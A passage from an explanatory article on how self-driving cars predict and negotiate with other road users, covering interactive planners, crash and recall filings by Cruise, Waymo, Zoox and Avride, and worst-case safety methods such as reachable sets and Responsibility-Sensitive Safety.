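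Neither version protects the car from a mode that the model failed to predict. Worst-case safety filters try to cover that case by considering everything the other driver could physically do. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most contingency planners also do not explicitly consider vehicles that may be hidden from view.

### Moving to find out what the other driver will do

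Like a human merger, a self-driving car can edge towards the gap and watch the response. Mustafa and colleagues built a planner that can do this, using a step-by-step model called SMART. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The planner makes many random variations of its previous plan and groups similar ones together.
2. For one plan in each group, SMART generates several possible responses by the other road users, each with a probability.
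3. The planner estimates the risk of a collision and adds costs for leaving the intended path or speed.
4. It averages the plans, giving much more weight to cheaper ones, and carries out only the first command.

The weight of a plan with cost $S$ is proportional to $e^{-S/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, a plan gets about 7.4 times the weight of one whose cost is 2 higher.

If the car hangs back, the model's predictions for the driver stay split between yielding and going first, and the driver's possible positions cover a large area. If the car edges over, the predictions may settle on one of the two. This can lower the estimated risk, so the planner prefers to edge over even though it has no separate instruction to gather information. If the driver does not give way, the estimated risk of entering rises and the car holds back.

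The researchers compared this planner with four simpler ones in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. All five planners used SMART for prediction and faced simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative, with 20 runs in each of three scenarios.

| Planner | Lane merges completed | Collisions, on-ramp | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
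| Predicts first, then plans | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Conditions on its previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Conditions on each plan, keeps one response | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Conditions on each plan, fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Full method | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

On the on-ramp, the three simpler plan-conditioned planners crashed more often than the one that ignored its own influence, because they were too confident that the approaching car would yield. SMART was overconfident even though it predicts step by step, so causal consistency alone evidently did not prevent the problem. The planner that ignored its own influence was the slowest there and still crashed in two of 20 runs.

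With samples this small, a planner that would crash in 14% of such encounters still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. The merge rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 runs, not 20. Mustafa and colleagues built the four simpler planners themselves to isolate the effect of each design choice, so the results do not show how the original systems would have performed.

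### INTERACT and the benefit of conditioning

Running a prediction model for every candidate plan takes time. INTERACT, the planner by Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, instead picks five distinct manoeuvres, called anchors, such as an early or late lane change at different speeds. A prediction model called SMART then predicts how others would respond to each anchor over the next few seconds. This approach relies on the assumption that people respond mainly to a car's intended manoeuvre and not to its exact path.

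INTERACT then improves each anchor without running the prediction again. It tries 24 variations, keeps the best six, generates new variations around them and repeats this for ten rounds. Each variation is scored by

$$S(\text{plan},\text{predicted response})-\lambda\,\bar d ,$$

where $S$ rewards safety, progress and comfort, and $\bar d$ is the average distance in metres between the variation and its anchor. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the plan close to the one that the predicted response belongs to.

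Without the penalty, the car made more progress but more often came too close to a collision. Its time-to-collision score fell by 6.3 points on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios and by 6.7 on a set of lane changes. The planner was exploiting a response predicted for a different plan, the danger Tang and colleagues had warned about.

To isolate the value of plan-conditioned prediction, the researchers changed only the predictions that INTERACT used. Scores run from 0 to 100.

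| Predictions used | Difficult nuPlan scenarios | interPlan lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Same model, not conditioned | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Constant velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Conditioning made no real difference in the difficult nuPlan scenarios but raised the score by 4.36 points on interPlan, a set of hand-made scenarios that includes lane changes in dense traffic. The gain came from faster progress, since no version caused a collision in the lane changes. There were only 30 lane changes, so a single complete failure would lower the score by 3.3 points.

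INTERACT also scored higher on lane changes than BIBeR, which scored 81.17, or 84.53 when it first discarded plans that conflicted with constant-velocity predictions. TerraZero, which learned to drive by practising against copies of itself, scored higher than INTERACT on the main nuPlan validation set (94.19 to 93.18) and on a commonly used subset of 80 interPlan scenarios (70.87 to 58.29). INTERACT scored higher on the full set of 335 interPlan scenarios (79.11 to 71.31).

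INTERACT's central assumption is that other drivers respond the same way to all variations on an anchor. This assumption is weakest where drivers are still settling who goes first. The other driver may judge from a small drift or a slight change in speed whether the car is going to enter, so two variations on the same anchor could produce opposite responses. Prediction also takes about 17 milliseconds for each half-second step. With ten steps, plus the time to generate and improve the anchors, one cycle takes about 0.24 seconds even when the computer handles all five anchors at once.

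### When prediction is not a separate output

TerraZero has no explicit prediction stage, and neither do some end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into a driving decision. Such a system may still predict what others will do, but only in the network's internal values. If it merges successfully in front of another driver, a tester cannot easily tell whether it predicted that the driver would yield or didn't account for the driver.

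A network trained end to end can still be misled by the merge data. If it imitates human mergers and can detect the same signs, it may learn to enter when they do, but if it misses the signs, it can learn only that people enter 60% of the time. If it then enters at random in 600 of the 1,000 encounters, it will meet an unwilling driver in about 240 of them, compared with 30 for the human mergers. Camera images can include waves and glances that a list of tracked objects leaves out, which helps if the network learns to use them.

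With a separate prediction model, engineers can compare predictions with what happened, check them for missing modes and trace a bad plan to a bad prediction. Ullrich and colleagues warn that systems made of a single network lack these intermediate checks. They add that the checks are also somewhat less useful in modular systems when prediction and planning depend on each other. Each module may pass its own tests and exchange only permitted values, but the feedback between them may still make the car behave badly.

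Jeon and colleagues tried to check such hidden predictions by altering the values that represented another car's future position inside three driving models, then looking at whether each model's own plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART. The models therefore often used these predictions, but in nearly 40% of cases altering them had no visible effect on the plan. Even when a system displays a prediction, testers need to check that the planner relies on it.

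The same study found that models sometimes rely on other cars in ways they shouldn't. When the researchers removed all other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, the models drove off the road more often and made less progress. The effect was smaller for models trained on more data.

Researchers are trying to remove false cues of this kind. Some training methods hide the car ahead or the self-driving car's own state so that the planner cannot rely too heavily on either. *CausalVAD* (2026) adds components to an end-to-end network to correct for correlations that are not causal. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) uses physics and geometry to judge which influences on a trained planner's plan are genuine, without retraining the planner. These methods can reduce reliance on irrelevant objects, but they cannot recover cues from other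 drivers that the sensors never recorded.

### Negotiating by message

Connected cars could avoid much of this guesswork by telling each other what they intend to do. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Ekenstedt, 2019) describes a protocol in which a car without priority asks to enter a shared stretch of road, and the cars with priority grant or deny the request. If they grant it, the requesting car receives priority, which it gives up after the manoeuvre. At the lane closure, the self-driving car would know before moving over that the car behind the gap had agreed to make room.

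Ekenstedt tested the protocol in simulations of one car turning left across the path of another. Some runs included lost messages, inaccurate positions or a car that broke the priority rules. A separate program estimated the risk of a collision and triggered emergency braking when the risk was high. The protocol and the risk program together led to fewer collisions and near collisions than either did alone. The tests involved only two vehicles, and the protocol allows each car to hold only one grant at a time.

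Human drivers are the main obstacle, because a car can transmit its position and speed automatically but cannot guarantee that its driver will brake. If the driver has to answer the request, they may answer too late or still do something else. Ekenstedt also notes that the protocol depends on vehicles following it, so malicious drivers could abuse it, for instance by sending false information.

Many road users would have no way to reply to a self-driving car's messages. If 30% of cars could exchange messages and were spread evenly through traffic, a self-driving car at an all-way stop with three other cars could get replies from all three only 2.7% of the time. Pedestrians and cyclists would reduce that further. Messages can help self-driving cars coordinate with each other, but in mixed traffic each car still has to predict what the people around it will do.

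## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong predictions

Wrong predictions have also contributed to crashes on public roads, and US rules put some of these on record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says it has required companies since June 2021 to report a crash that caused injury or property damage if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report. Recalled robotaxis seldom go to a workshop, because the company that owns them updates their software, often before filing the recall report.

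### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus made of two sections joined by a flexible coupling. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's system detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead, but then the rear section hid the front one. The system kept predicting that the front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, when the bus was actually slowing down, so the car braked too late.

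The car gave more weight to an assumption about the part of the bus its sensors could no longer detect than to the rear section, which was directly ahead and slowing. Cruise had introduced the fault in a January software release. It updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, but the pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

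Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion but does not describe the predicted path. A model might wrongly predict that the angled pickup would swing in behind the truck towing it or travel in the direction it pointed.

Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it probably is. The second collision still matters because the 444 recalled systems had the same weakness. Two human drivers would have judged the pickup separately, but a situation that led one of these cars to a wrong prediction was likely to cause the same error in another.

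### Too much confidence in one outcome

Neither the bus driver nor the tow truck driver was negotiating with the self-driving car. In two other cases, the driver of an ordinary car had two plausible options, and the self-driving system prepared for the wrong one.

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic that no signal was holding back. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the system predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the junction. The other driver moved out of the turn lane, went straight on and hit the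 Cruise car's rear right side.

The car's lane suggested a right turn, but the car was going too fast to make one without braking hard. Taking a corner with a 10-metre radius at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 32 metres per second squared, more than three times what ordinary tyres can provide. To slow to a manageable 15 mph, the driver would have needed about 17 metres of very hard braking. Cruise did not report how far away the car was when the system made its prediction, so it is unclear whether the car could still have turned right.

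Police found the other driver most at fault, but Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area it served. It gradually brought the turns back after a software update on 6 July. Cruise said the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

Cruise also said that this was the only such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Because the figure rests on a single crash, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 22,000 and one in 4.9 million. The total also includes turns with no oncoming car nearby, so it shows little about how well the system handled turns in which another driver did something unexpected.

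Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns the second case, in which an unoccupied robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. The defect arises when a car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the Zoox system could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out. It then planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time when the car stayed where it was.

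A driver who edges out of a driveway may be about to go, or may be trying to see past a parked car or hoping that someone will make room. As with the driver behind the gap at the lane closure, the first small movement fits both modes, pulling out and stopping. At 40 mph, the robotaxi covers 18 metres every second it waits for clearer evidence. But if it steers early to pass behind a car it expects to pull out, and the driver stops instead, it is steering towards that car. Zoox did not describe the path its robotaxi chose, but a planner that kept a fallback for each mode would also have had to leave room in case the driver stopped.

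Zoox paused all driverless operation after the crash. Two days later, after its simulations showed that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, it resumed service in areas with lower speeds. It updated all 270 affected systems by 17 April.

### Avride's lane changes

The most extensive record of failed negotiation concerns Avride, which has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. On 6 May 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a trained operator in the driver's seat. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), investigators saw on video that Avride cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them, failed to slow for vehicles that were stopped or entering their lane, and hit stationary objects. NHTSA wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

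Avride had already sent the regulator a short account of each crash. In Avride's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) on one collision in December 2025, a car travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) came up behind a parked pickup, began to move into the left lane and hit a van already there. In the same month, Avride reported a car that moved right at 7 mph and struck the rear left side of a heavy truck. In February 2026, according to Avride, one of its cars began to change lanes in slow traffic when a pickup was already mostly past it, and touched the pickup's rear corner at 2 mph.

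By Avride's account, none of these three drivers did anything surprising. The van and the truck kept going, and the pickup was pulling ahead. Even a model that assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed and heading would probably have predicted a conflict. The system may have expected the other driver to make room, misjudged the other vehicle's position, or predicted its movement correctly but left too small a margin. The crash reports do not show which explanation is right.

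In six other crashes that the regulator cited, Avride said another driver moved into its car's path. One driver turned right across two lanes into a parking garage at the last second. Another crossed two lanes to turn left, and both vehicles needed a tow. A third "cut off" the Avride car while trying to park. In February and March, three more drivers came out of a parking lot or past a stop sign without properly stopping.

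Avride drew on such cases in its reply to the investigation, telling Carrier Management (2026) that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that "many of the events were precipitated by the actions of other road users". The regulator reviewed video of the same crashes and listed failure to slow for vehicles entering the lane among the problems. Both accounts can be true, since an attentive person might foresee that another driver will break a rule. Better prediction might not have helped in one of the stop sign crashes, though, because the SUV struck the rear of the Avride car after most of the car had passed.

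Some of the crashes did not involve negotiation with other road users. One car hit a stationary dumpster at 17 mph. The Next Web reports that the only injury, a minor one, occurred when an Avride car clipped the open door of a parked pickup.

#### The recall

Avride filed a recall of 223 systems on 19 August 2026. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) is narrower than the investigation because it covers only sideways movements. The system could merge, veer or swerve into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or keeping a safe distance from it. Some of these movements were abrupt reactions to a conflict that was already developing. Avride says the cause is conditions in which the system may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The wording resembles Zoox's, but Avride does not mention prediction, so the link to a wrong prediction is an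 inference.

The recall also shows a limit of human supervision. According to Avride, the movements could come with so little warning, even with the indicator on, that the operator had too little time to prevent a collision.

Avride released three updates between January and March 2026 and had installed the last one on all affected cars by 27 April. The updates restrict sideways movements and the choice of target lane, and stop the car from changing lanes if the system detects a possible conflict. These limits on the planner can make the car safer without improving its predictions, but they work only if the system detects the conflict. A car that abandons a lane change whenever a conflict seems possible may also get stuck in dense traffic. A further update, which warns the operator of a possible collision, had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August.

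Avride's claim that the first three updates "resolved" the problem is doubtful. In April 2026, an Avride car in Austin signalled, moved left around a stationary work truck and hit a pickup that was driving straight ahead in the left lane. Avride listed the car's software as RC-03-27. The last of the three updates was RC-03-26, and the release names appear to be dates, so the car's software was apparently one day newer. The crash matches the defect as Avride defined it. Either the new limits did not cover this situation, the system did not recognise the conflict, or RC-03-27 somehow lacked the fix.

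Two other crashes show that lane changes are hard even when the car does not simply drive into its neighbour. In one, in April, an Avride car moved right into a middle lane to avoid a parked work truck, and a pickup moved left into the same lane. Avride says that its car had completed the move and that the pickup cut it off. Like the example of the van and the driver who both want one gap, this case calls for joint prediction.

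In May, an Avride car running RC-03-27 signalled left after a traffic light turned green. The driver behind also moved left and tried to overtake. Avride reports that its car detected the other one and braked, as the updates were presumably meant to make it do. The overtaking driver braked too, and the two cars did not collide, but a box truck ran into the back of the overtaking driver's car.

Avride and NHTSA disagree about which software versions were affected. Avride's report covers all versions before the 14 July 2026 release, including some that Avride says were already fixed. NHTSA's reply (2026) covers only versions before RC-01-05, the first of the January updates. Avride also wrote that the investigation cited 21 incidents, but NHTSA's opening document lists 16.

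In early December 2026, The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* still listed the August recall as the latest step. The service has continued, and Koetsier (2026) reports in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of* that Avride has completed more than 100,000 commercial rides in Dallas and driven over 2 million autonomous miles.

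### The cost of caution and courtesy

A less assertive car still needs good predictions. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars within four days. Zoox reported that its car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lines of traffic came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from one side of the lane to the other. The car's system wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

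In both cases the car braked for a crash that was not going to happen, and the rider behind had no reason to expect it. Hard braking passes part of the risk to whoever is following, even though it is often treated as the safe response to uncertainty.

Hesitation can also lead to a crash when a human operator takes over. In March 2026, an Avride car began a left turn from a stop sign, then hesitated because an SUV was approaching. Avride says the operator took over and reversed, but a Jeep behind the car had begun to move forward, and the two collided.

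American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car in Georgia that had stopped for such a bus and then driven around it. The car had nobody on board to supervise it. According to NHTSA, it passed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and then continued down the bus's other side past the extended stop arm.

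Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 systems, describes how a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could start moving again. The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature caused no known problems until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the way.

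The law already specified who should wait, so no negotiation was needed, but the system treated a stationary bus as a road user that wanted to get past. The case also supports Ullrich and colleagues' warning about feedback between modules. The courtesy feature had worked acceptably with the old predictions, and the new prediction method may have been better in most traffic, but the combination of the feature and the new method made the cars break the law.

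Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated all affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over making way. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the updates. On 24 November, the regulator's email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited 19 incidents documented by the district and asked whether Waymo would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

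A year later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The new inquiry was still open in early December 2026. NHTSA states that most of the incidents identified in its original investigation happened after the fix. This does not prove that the fix did nothing, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. The later incidents may also have other causes, which the regulator is trying to identify.

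### How the causes compare

The table shows whether each case involved a negotiation or an unusual object, whether the company named excessive confidence as a cause, and the time from the first known event until all affected cars had the update.

| Case | Negotiation | Unusual object | Confidence named as a cause | Time to full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | Partly | No | No | 33 days |
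| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | No | Yes | No | 2 days |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | No | Yes | No | 32 days |
| Zoox, hard braking, 2024 | Partly | No | No | 197 days |
| Zoox, driveway, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | 9 days |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Wrongly assumed | No | No | 56 days |
| Avride, lane changes, 2025–26 | Yes | No | Yes | 4 to 5 months |

Confidence is a stated cause only in the two clearest cases of negotiation. That makes sense, because a system that commits to one outcome while the negotiation is still open has made a mistake, even if things turn out well by luck. The Cruise left turn arguably belongs with these two cases. Cruise described it as a choice between two risks, but the system acted on a prediction that the other driver would turn right, and the driver never did.

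Faults involving an unusual object have a comparatively clear remedy. Engineers can, for example, train the system on how an articulated bus slows down and then test it on articulated buses. A negotiation fault can appear with any vehicle in any lane, so it is harder to define and test for. The two remedies after which similar incidents occurred, those for Avride's lane changes and Waymo's school buses, both concerned how the car responds to its predictions of what other road users intend.

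Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the update times are not a fair measure of difficulty. Cruise and Zoox could take longer to update their software because they had already restricted where or how their cars drove. Waymo's school bus remedy also received far more outside scrutiny than the others because a school district kept documenting violations, while nobody was counting how Cruise's cars behaved behind articulated buses.

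### What the filings leave out

Companies write the crash and recall reports themselves, so they choose how to describe what happened. Where Avride wrote that an SUV "cut off" its car, another writer might have said that the car failed to anticipate the SUV. The public copies of Avride's reports have street names and exact dates removed, which makes them hard to check against other evidence. Most of its reports from December to March also give the software version only as "v1.0", so outsiders can't tell whether the cars that crashed in February and March had received the January updates.

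The absence of a recall is weak evidence that a system predicts well, because whether a company files one can depend on its discussions with the regulator. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), its original submission on the left-turn crash, shows that the regulator suggested the filing and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Zoox maintained for months that its hard braking was not a defect, then filed in March 2025 in light of the regulator's view.

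Recalls also don't show how often wrong predictions cause crashes. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged during the preceding 30 seconds. The Cruise, Waymo and Zoox recalls were based on seven crashes from that period. Wrong predictions may have contributed to many or few of the others.

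The reporting rule applies only to crashes with damage or injury, so it leaves out near misses. This omission matters particularly for negotiation. If a self-driving car pushes into a gap and the other driver brakes sharply to avoid it, the merge succeeds and no report follows, although the prediction that the driver would yield came true only because the driver had no choice. Before deciding on the recall, Avride reviewed its records of near misses and operator takeovers, but its filing contains no figures from either.

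The companies also disclose little about causes. Cruise and Waymo left the cause field empty or marked it as not reported, and explained the fault in general terms elsewhere. None of the companies published the predicted trajectories or their probabilities. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the Zoox system had no prediction in which the driver stopped (mode collapse) or had one but gave it too low a probability (poor calibration). These faults need different fixes. Zoox describes its remedy only as "a software update to address the issues identified above".

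## Planning for every manoeuvre another driver could make

The Zoox system's mistaken prediction would have mattered less if its planner had kept clear of every place the other car could reach. Several methods do this by assuming limits on what a driver can do, such as how hard a car can brake, and looking for plans that avoid a collision under any motion within those limits. They prove that a plan avoids collisions instead of estimating the probability of one, but the proof holds only while road users stay within the limits.

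### Computing where a driver could be

A reachable set contains all the positions a road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its motion. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, assume five limits for another vehicle:

1. Its total acceleration, in any direction, stays below a maximum.
2. It stops speeding up at a top speed, which developers can set somewhat above the speed limit.
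3. Above a certain speed, engine power limits its acceleration further.
4. It does not reverse in its lane.
5. It stays on the road, and changes lanes only where markings and rules allow.

The limits on total acceleration and engine power come from physics. The others come mainly from traffic rules, so a driver can break them.

Computing the exact set under all five limits takes too long for use in traffic. The software therefore computes two simpler shapes, each larger than necessary, and keeps only the area where they overlap. The first shape uses the limit on total acceleration. For a vehicle at position $s_0$ with velocity $v_0$, it is a circle with centre $c$ and radius $r$:

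$$c(t)=s_0+v_0t,\qquad r(t)=\tfrac12 a_{\max}t^2 .$$

The first shape is a circle centred where the vehicle would be if it kept its velocity. Its radius is the furthest that braking, steering or accelerating could move the vehicle from that point. The software cuts off the part that the vehicle could reach only by reversing. For the second shape, the software computes how far the vehicle could get along its lane if it drove at full power and cut every corner, and assumes it could be anywhere across the lane's width. Both shapes contain every permitted motion, so their overlap does too. The software also removes any area outside the road.

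The table applies this to the human driver at the lane closure, travelling at 5 metres per second. As in Althoff and Magdici's tests, the car can accelerate at up to 10 metres per second squared, and engine power lowers that limit at speeds above 10 metres per second. Distances are in metres ahead of the front bumper's starting point.

| Time | Centre of circle | Radius | Furthest point of circle | Furthest point along lane |
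|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 s | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 2 s | 10 | 20 | 30 | 27.1 |
| 3 s | 15 | 45 | 60 | 49.4 |

The back of the lorry starts 10 metres ahead and moves at 5 metres per second. After one second it is 15 metres ahead, and the driver could have reached 9.8 metres, which leaves 5.2 metres for the self-driving car. After about 1.5 seconds, the driver's reachable set covers the whole gap. These figures assume the driver can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, which few ordinary cars can do, but even with a limit of 3 the set would cover the gap after 2.6 seconds. The lorry also has a reachable set, which includes braking. If it braked at 10 metres per second squared, it would stop within 1.25 metres, and after one second there might be only 1.4 metres between the two vehicles.

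### Keeping an escape manoeuvre available

Because the sets grow so quickly, a plan that had to avoid them for several seconds would rarely get anywhere. Althoff and Magdici therefore use an ordinary prediction for the long-term plan and check only its first part against the reachable sets, together with an escape manoeuvre. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The car follows a plan that the software has already checked. The plan ends with an escape to a safe state, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder or a safe distance behind another vehicle.
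2. The software computes new reachable sets from the latest sensor data.
3. The planner proposes new plans, each with its own escape manoeuvre.
4. If a whole proposal stays clear of the sets, the car switches to it. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, and carries out the old escape manoeuvre unless a new proposal passes in time.

At the lane closure, the car could escape by stopping before the roadworks. Escaping becomes difficult once the car crosses the line, because the driver behind can then reach the same place.

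To delay emergency manoeuvres as long as possible, the planner in Breşug's *Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles with Safety Guarantees* (2021) searches for the latest moment at which one is still certain to exist. *Road Occupancy Prediction of Traffic Participants*, by Althoff, Heß and Gambert, earlier proposed a similar approach for cars with a human driver, in which the system takes over only when few safe manoeuvres remain.

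Another road user can still hit the car even if its plan passes the check. Althoff and Magdici count a plan as safe for all time once the car has reached its safe state, because the car is not at fault if someone runs into it there.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Althoff and Magdici tested their sets on recordings from the US-101, one of the two highways in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues. They computed the set of positions each vehicle could occupy over the next two seconds and compared it with where the vehicle went. None of the 1,074 vehicles left its set. The computation took about 0.2 seconds per vehicle, and the software can process vehicles in parallel.

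This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because drivers on a busy highway seldom reach accelerations near 10 metres per second squared. Sets this large would enclose most of their cars even if other parts of the model were wrong. To find out whether the sets were needlessly large, the researchers also simulated a BMW 320i in detail, including its suspension and tyres, under many combinations of steering and pedal inputs. The simulated car came close to the edges of its set in every half-second interval, so a car can reach most of the area, although few drivers would try to.

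If a driver breaks one of the assumed limits, the software can drop that limit for that vehicle. It then plans for a larger set of manoeuvres, and the self-driving car becomes more careful. But the software has to detect the violation first. In Cruise's left-turn crash, for example, a limit based on lane rules could have excluded the oncoming driver's path until the driver took it.

The researchers also tested the whole planner in simulation, altering one recorded vehicle to swerve twice towards the self-driving car's lane. The car could safely continue after the first swerve. After the second, it carried out its escape manoeuvre until a new plan passed the check. However, the reachable sets in this demonstration covered only half a second. The car was travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and would have needed at least two seconds to stop, so the check apparently did not cover the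 whole escape manoeuvre.

### Situations from which a driver can force a collision

Checking a fixed plan against a reachable set leaves out the fact that the self-driving car will keep watching and reacting. If the driver beside it swerves, it can swerve too. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, take this into account with backward reachability, which starts from collisions and works back in time. It finds every situation from which the other driver could force a collision, whatever the self-driving car did:

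$$\mathcal{A}=\{x:\ \exists u_H\ \ \forall u_R\ \ \exists s\le T\ \text{ with }\ x(s)\in\mathcal{C}\}.$$

Here $x$ describes the two cars' relative position and heading and their speeds, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the states in which they touch. A state belongs to $\mathcal{A}$ if the human has some way of driving, $u_H$, that leads to a collision within time $T$ whatever the self-driving car's response, $u_R$. Outside $\mathcal{A}$, the self-driving car always has at least one response that avoids a collision within that time.

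The computation is too slow to run in traffic, so the researchers did it in advance. They divided seven variables into a grid of about 10 million points, which took a desktop computer 70 hours. The car then looked up the stored result 100 times a second. The stored value is roughly how close the cars would come if the human tried to cause a collision and the self-driving car did its best to avoid one. A value of −0.3 means they would overlap by 30 centimetres.

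Leung and colleagues tested this on a full-scale car that had to swap lanes with a car beside it at about 8 metres per second. For safety, the other car was a virtual one that a person steered with a joystick or, in some slower trials, a tenth-scale model. The person sometimes swerved blindly towards the test car. When the stored value came close to zero, the software allowed only steering and braking commands that would not lower it further. The test car then left its planned path only as far as necessary, whereas a version that switched to full evasive action swerved far out of its lane.

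The test car avoided the swerving car, but the value still fell below zero in every version, in one case from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A determined driver could then have forced a crash. The value fell mainly because the stored computation assumed the car could change its steering instantly, whereas the real steering took about two seconds to move from one limit to the other. A larger safety buffer would not have solved this. Leung and colleagues note that a buffer above 0.5 metres would have stopped the car from swapping lanes even with a careful driver beside it. Even with the 5-centimetre buffer they used, the test car could swerve away from a car that was slightly off-centre in its own lane.

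### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No planner can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which can do nothing if one of them drives into it. The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas.

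The best known of these formulas gives the minimum following distance. German law, which Breşug cites, requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, but gives no number. In RSS, a car at speed $v_r$ behind a vehicle at speed $v_f$ must keep a distance of at least

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{leader}}} .$$

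The first two terms are the distance the car covers during its response time $\rho$ if, in the worst case, it is accelerating at rate $a$. The third is its stopping distance when braking at rate $b_{\text{own}}$. The last is the distance the leader travels while braking at $b_{\text{leader}}$, the maximum rate assumed in the model.

Suppose the lane closure is on a faster road, where everyone travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the self-driving car is about to merge behind the lorry. The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The lorry can brake at 8 m/s². The car covers 7.9 metres before it responds and 34.0 metres while braking, and the lorry takes 14.1 metres to stop, so the car must stay at least 27.8 metres behind.

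If the model assumes that the lorry brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, the lorry needs 28.1 metres to stop, and the required distance falls to 13.8 metres. Changing only this assumption about how hard another driver will brake halves the required distance. If the car follows at 13.8 metres but the lorry brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car can respond as the formula allows and still hit the lorry at about 10.6 metres per second (38 km/h). The car might avoid the collision by braking harder than the formula requires, but the proof no longer applies.

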